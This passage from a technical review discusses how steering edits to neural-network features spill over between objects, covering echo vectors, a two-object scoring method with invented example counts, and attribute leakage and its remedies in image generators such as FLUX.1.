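A model may also have more than one vector for "blue". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, start from the problem that adding two feature vectors loses their order. A model could avoid this by transforming one of them first:

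r = x + Ay

Here x describes the current item, y describes an earlier one, and A is a fixed matrix. In an invented example, red is (1, 0, 0, 0), blue is (0, 1, 0, 0), and A moves the first two numbers into the last two places. At the token "circle", x is the circle's colour and y is the square's.

| | x + y | x + Ay |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Blue square, red circle | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

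The two scenes have the same plain sum but different transformed sums. The drawback of the transformation is that red now has two vectors, (1, 0, 0, 0) for the current object and (0, 0, 1, 0) for the earlier one. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo vectors. If A is random and the vectors have thousands of numbers, the two will be almost at right angles, so a sparse autoencoder would probably list them as unrelated features.

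A vector built from texts where either object can be red will contain both echoes, and steering with it will push both objects towards red. If the vector is built from a single token position, it may contain only one echo.

Wattenberg and Viégas consider a probe for toxic language that reads only the last token of a prompt, which might be a harmless word like "the". The probe would learn the echo of the previous word's toxicity. Removing that echo might do little if the model's next word depends more on the toxicity of the current word. The best vector for predicting toxicity would then differ from the best one for reducing it. They call their arguments conjectural.

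Adding the new colour may also not be enough. Adding red to (0, 1, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 1, 0), in which the circle is both red and blue, so the edit has to subtract blue as well. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports a similar result in the image generator FLUX.1. With the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", amplifying blue features had no visible effect, and suppressing red ones mostly produced a green apple. Doing both produced a blue apple in three of five images.

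### Evidence for echoes

*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect support. It found that several of GPT-2's weight matrices are close to orthogonal, and such matrices could create echoes that later layers can tell apart. But the paper didn't look for echoes or try steering with them.

Bogdan and Lindsey came closest to a direct test when they recovered Alice's traits from the tokens describing Bob. The probe weights for a trait of the current character were almost uncorrelated with those for the same trait of the previous character (r = 0.11), as you would expect from echoes. However, if A only rotated the vectors, any two traits should be as similar for the previous character as for the current one. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.34. So the model seems to have separate vectors for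 a trait of the current character and the same trait of the previous one, but a single rotation doesn't relate them, unless noise in the probes explains the 0.34.

They also steered with these vectors. In a list containing "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", they edited the token "cool" by subtracting the direction for "the previous character is tall" and adding the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report that two neighbours had opposite traits, and steering the other way made it less likely. But steering with such vectors had no effect when the model had to recite the list. An experimenter who used only one of these tests would conclude either that Alice's trait had changed (from the question about opposite traits) or that the steering had failed (from the recited list).

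Steering in both directions also exposed a false positive. When Bogdan and Lindsey steered Alice's own trait at her own token, the model reported more conflicts whichever direction they steered. They took this as a sign that the edit was damaging the model.

### A test with two objects

A better test covers both objects. Suppose the prompt is "The square is red. The circle is blue", and an edit is supposed to make only the square green. The experimenter asks for each object's colour in a separate run, with red, blue, green and yellow as the options, and varies the colours and their order across trials.

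Yellow is in neither the text nor the edit, so a yellow answer is probably a guess. If a guessing model picks each object's color independently, with all four colors equally likely, then all 16 pairs of answers are equally likely, and 7 of them include yellow. In this invented example, 70 of 1,000 trials include a yellow answer, so about 70 × 16 / 7 = 160 trials were guesses, or 10 for each pair. The table gives the counts for two edits before and after subtracting the guesses.

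| Outcome | Square, circle | Expected guesses | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the square changes | Green, blue | 10 | 210 → 200 | 450 → 440 |
| Both turn green | Green, green | 10 | 610 → 600 | 30 → 20 |
| Nothing changes | Red, blue | 10 | 50 → 40 | 150 → 140 |
| The colours swap | Blue, red | 10 | 10 → 0 | 250 → 240 |
| Other answers without yellow | Five pairs | 50 | 50 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
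| Any yellow answer | Seven pairs | 70 | 70 → 0 | 70 → 0 |

If the model never guesses without steering, the 160 guesses count as damage. The scores are then:

| Score | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Target changed | 80% | 46% |
| Other object unchanged | 24% | 58% |
| Average of those two | 52% | 52% |
| Colours swapped | 0% | 24% |
| Output damaged | 16% | 16% |
| Only the target changed | 20% | 44% |

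The two edits have the same average, but edit B does what the experimenter wanted more than twice as often. Someone who looked only at the target object would choose edit A, which usually turns both objects green.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar correction for steering towards one human value without changing others. It defines spillover as the effect on everything except the target, and subtracts that from the effect on the target. With these counts, edit A scores 80 − 60 = 20 points and edit B scores 46 − 2 = 44. This exposes the spillover, but it counts edit B's 240 swaps as no change, so swaps are still worth reporting separately.

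The correction for guessing can fail here, because a vector for "green" may make a guessing model favour green. One check is to add an object with no stated colour, such as "The triangle is large", and ask what colour it is. If steering raises the share of "green" answers, the vector is promoting the word whatever the question is about. Another check is to steer with other vectors of the same length. When Shih and colleagues tried this, some of those vectors worked as well as the intended one in Qwen, but none did in Llama.

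Colour questions can also miss damage to longer answers. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers scored about 80 and 88. So the experimenter should also have the model write a few sentences about the scene and score those.

### Scoring pictures

The same questions work for a vision-language model that describes a picture, but the experimenter should repeat them with a plain grey image. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, models answered up to 56% of three-option colour questions correctly without the picture, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

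For an image generator, the experimenter can generate each image with and without the edit from the same starting noise, then have people label the colours without knowing which version they are seeing. They should label the background as well as the objects, because the edit can change either. When Mazur and colleagues amplified red features in 80 images of a red object and a blue one, the blue object turned red in 25% of the images and the surroundings turned red in 62.5%.

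It also helps to include an object without an adjective. *Detail++* (2025) reports that such objects often pick up attributes meant for others, and that colour and texture mismatches get worse as the number of subjects grows.

Scoring only one object can also hide a swap in images. Mazur and colleagues tried to move a red object from the left half of an image to the right. Suppressing a feature for "left" at a strength of 30 moved it in 78% of images. But in their example with a red house and a blue car, this mirrored the scene, so the car moved too. Amplifying "right" while suppressing "left", each at a strength of 10, moved the red object in 85% of images. In the same example, both objects ended up on the right, as intended.

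Their work on unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, shows why damage needs its own score. FLUX.1 tends to draw these objects red anyway. To prevent this, they suppressed a red feature together with three others, which they chose in several ways:

| How they chose the three extra features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
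| Red feature only, no extras | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Often active alongside the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Traced as causes of the red feature | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The method in the third row removed the red most often, over 99% of the time, but it also destroyed most of the objects, so we can't judge the methods by that rate alone. The gap between the last two methods in producing the requested colour wasn't statistically significant, so the main advantage of tracing was that it destroyed fewer objects.

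Scoring the model's attention maps instead of its finished pictures is risky, though it would take less compute. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) describes classifiers trained to identify spatial relations such as "left of" from these maps. They did well in training but failed during generation because they had learned to detect traces of the prompt's wording instead of what was in the picture.

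### Three ways to change only one object

The most obvious remedy for spillover is to change the feature only at the target's tokens, and experiments in language models support this. Feng and Steinhardt replaced one person's country without changing the other's, and Bogdan and Lindsey changed which character the model named as tall by patching those characters' own tokens. But both studies copied in activations from another text, which is gentler than adding a steering vector. Echoes are another risk. If an edit makes Alice short after Bob's tokens have copied "tall", the model might call Alice short but still compare Bob with someone tall. This is inferred from Bogdan and Lindsey's results, and they didn't test it. Starting the edit at an early layer should reduce the risk because Bob's tokens would then copy "short".

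Another remedy is to change the binding signal and leave the features alone. Swapping binding IDs has worked in experiments on language models, and Assouel and colleagues successfully did something similar with locations in a vision-language model. This approach can only rearrange features that are already present, so it's better suited to repairing a binding error than to adding something new. For example, a straight swap between a red square and a blue circle makes the square blue and the circle red, but it can't make the square green.

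The remaining option is to intervene before binding, so that the model binds the edited concept itself. In the language example, the edit would change "red" to "green" at the colour's own token in an early layer, before attention copies it anywhere. Every later copy, including any echoes, should then agree. At the first layer, this is almost the same as rewriting the prompt, so a run on "The square is green" is a useful comparison. None of the studies described here has tested such an edit with separate scores for both objects, so its advantage over the other remedies is an inference. The nearest tests are in image generators, where researchers have edited the prompt's tokens before denoising begins.

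### How attributes leak in image generators

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested whether the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into vectors, mixes up the objects. They encoded a whole prompt, blanked out all but one item's tokens, and generated an image from what was left. In FLUX.1, the token "dog" from "a green dog" contained no visual trace of green. Information crossed from one item to the other in about 11% of 15,950 pairs. So the encoder usually keeps items apart, which suggests that the image network has to do much of the binding.

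Leakage at this stage can still make the image wrong. In "a pool by a table", the token "pool" came to represent a pool table. FLUX.1's main encoder lets every token attend to every other, so a later word can change an earlier token's representation.

CLIP's text encoder, which many older generators use, processes text only from left to right. It also pads each prompt to a fixed length, usually 77 tokens, with copies of an end token. In *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024) argue that these end tokens cause much of the leakage, because each one collects information from the whole prompt. For "a red diamond and a golden apple", each end token contains information about both colors and both objects.

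Cross-attention then carries this mixture into the picture. Each image patch gives a weight to every text token and takes in a weighted sum:

input to patch p = sum over tokens t of weight(p, t) × value(t)

Suppose a patch on the apple gives 60% of its weight to "golden", 10% to "red" and 30% to the end tokens, and that half of the colour information in the end tokens is red. Red's share is then 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Blocking the word "red" at that patch removes 0.1 but leaves the 0.15 that arrives through the end tokens. Mun and colleagues found this kind of leakage in practice. Diamond-like decoration appeared on the apple even after they had restricted each object's words to its own region. Replacing the end tokens with zeros severely degraded the images, so that isn't a solution either.

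### Methods for reducing leakage

Two methods from 2023, Attend-and-Excite and SynGen, established the approach of correcting attention during generation. Attend-and-Excite adjusts the partly denoised image until at least one patch attends strongly to each object in the prompt, which mainly helps with objects the model would otherwise leave out. SynGen addresses binding more directly by parsing the prompt to find which adjective describes which noun, then adjusting the image so that the two words' attention maps overlap and unrelated words' maps don't. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes such remedies as treating leakage as a problem of where attention sends information. They can't do much about a token that already contains the wrong information.

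Mun and colleagues therefore changed both the tokens and the attention. Their editing method encodes each object's description separately, so that even the end tokens describe only one object, and uses each version only in that object's region. At every denoising step, it also copies the background from the original image. They measured two kinds of leakage with CLIP, by comparing each object's new description with the other objects' regions and with the background:

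| Method | Leakage into other edited objects | Leakage into the background |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier methods | 16.69–17.38 | 19.59–21.52 |
| Mun and colleagues' method | 15.28 | 16.03 |

Lower is better, but these are similarity scores, not percentages. An apple's region will resemble the words "a red pumpkin" to some extent even if nothing leaks, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining 15.28 is leakage. Copying the background also guarantees much of the improvement in the last column. The benchmark's 3,000 edits come from only 20 images.

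Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *BindEdit*, adjust the partly denoised image using attention maps at a resolution of 16 × 16. For each object, they calculate the share of attention that stays in the right region, once for attention from the image to the text and once for attention between image patches. They then minimise

loss = 1 − (text share × image share)

averaged over the objects. Multiplying the shares prevents a good one from hiding a bad one. Shares of 0.9 and 0.2 have an average of 0.55 but a product of only 0.18. The correction is strongest in the early steps, when attention is still spread out, and weakens as attention settles in the right place.

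Kaplan and colleagues worked with FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer, and corrected its text tokens before the first denoising step. In "bats fly around a baseball stadium", for example, they replaced the tokens for "bats" with a version encoded from "bats fly" alone. They tested this on 110 prompts with a word that models tend to misread:

| Model | No correction | Confining each item to a box | Replacing the tokens |
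|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 79% misread | 39% | 20% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 94% misread | 43% | 14% |

Kaplan and colleagues selected these prompts for causing errors, so the first column doesn't show a typical error rate. The errors also involve the wrong sense of a word. The method might help less when a colour appears on the wrong object if the encoder has kept the two items apart, because the leak must then happen during denoising. Kaplan and colleagues suggest DeLeaker, a 2025 method that reweights attention during denoising, as a complement to their own.

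Mazur and colleagues found evidence that a correction to the text has to come early in FLUX.1-schnell, which uses only four denoising steps. When they traced what activated particular image features, about 90% of the contributions came from the text tokens at the first step and 5% at the last. Suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text still supplied about a third of the contributions at the last step, so a later correction might work there.

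Their colour leakage experiment tested a possible cause at particular layers. With the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", text features for red at layer 3 contributed weakly to the image feature for blue at layer 10. Amplifying such features sometimes turned the blue object red, so they can cause leakage when amplified. But their normal contributions were 10 to 100 times weaker than the main ones, and the experiment doesn't show that they cause leakage at that strength. Suppressing them in images where the colours had already leaked would test this better.
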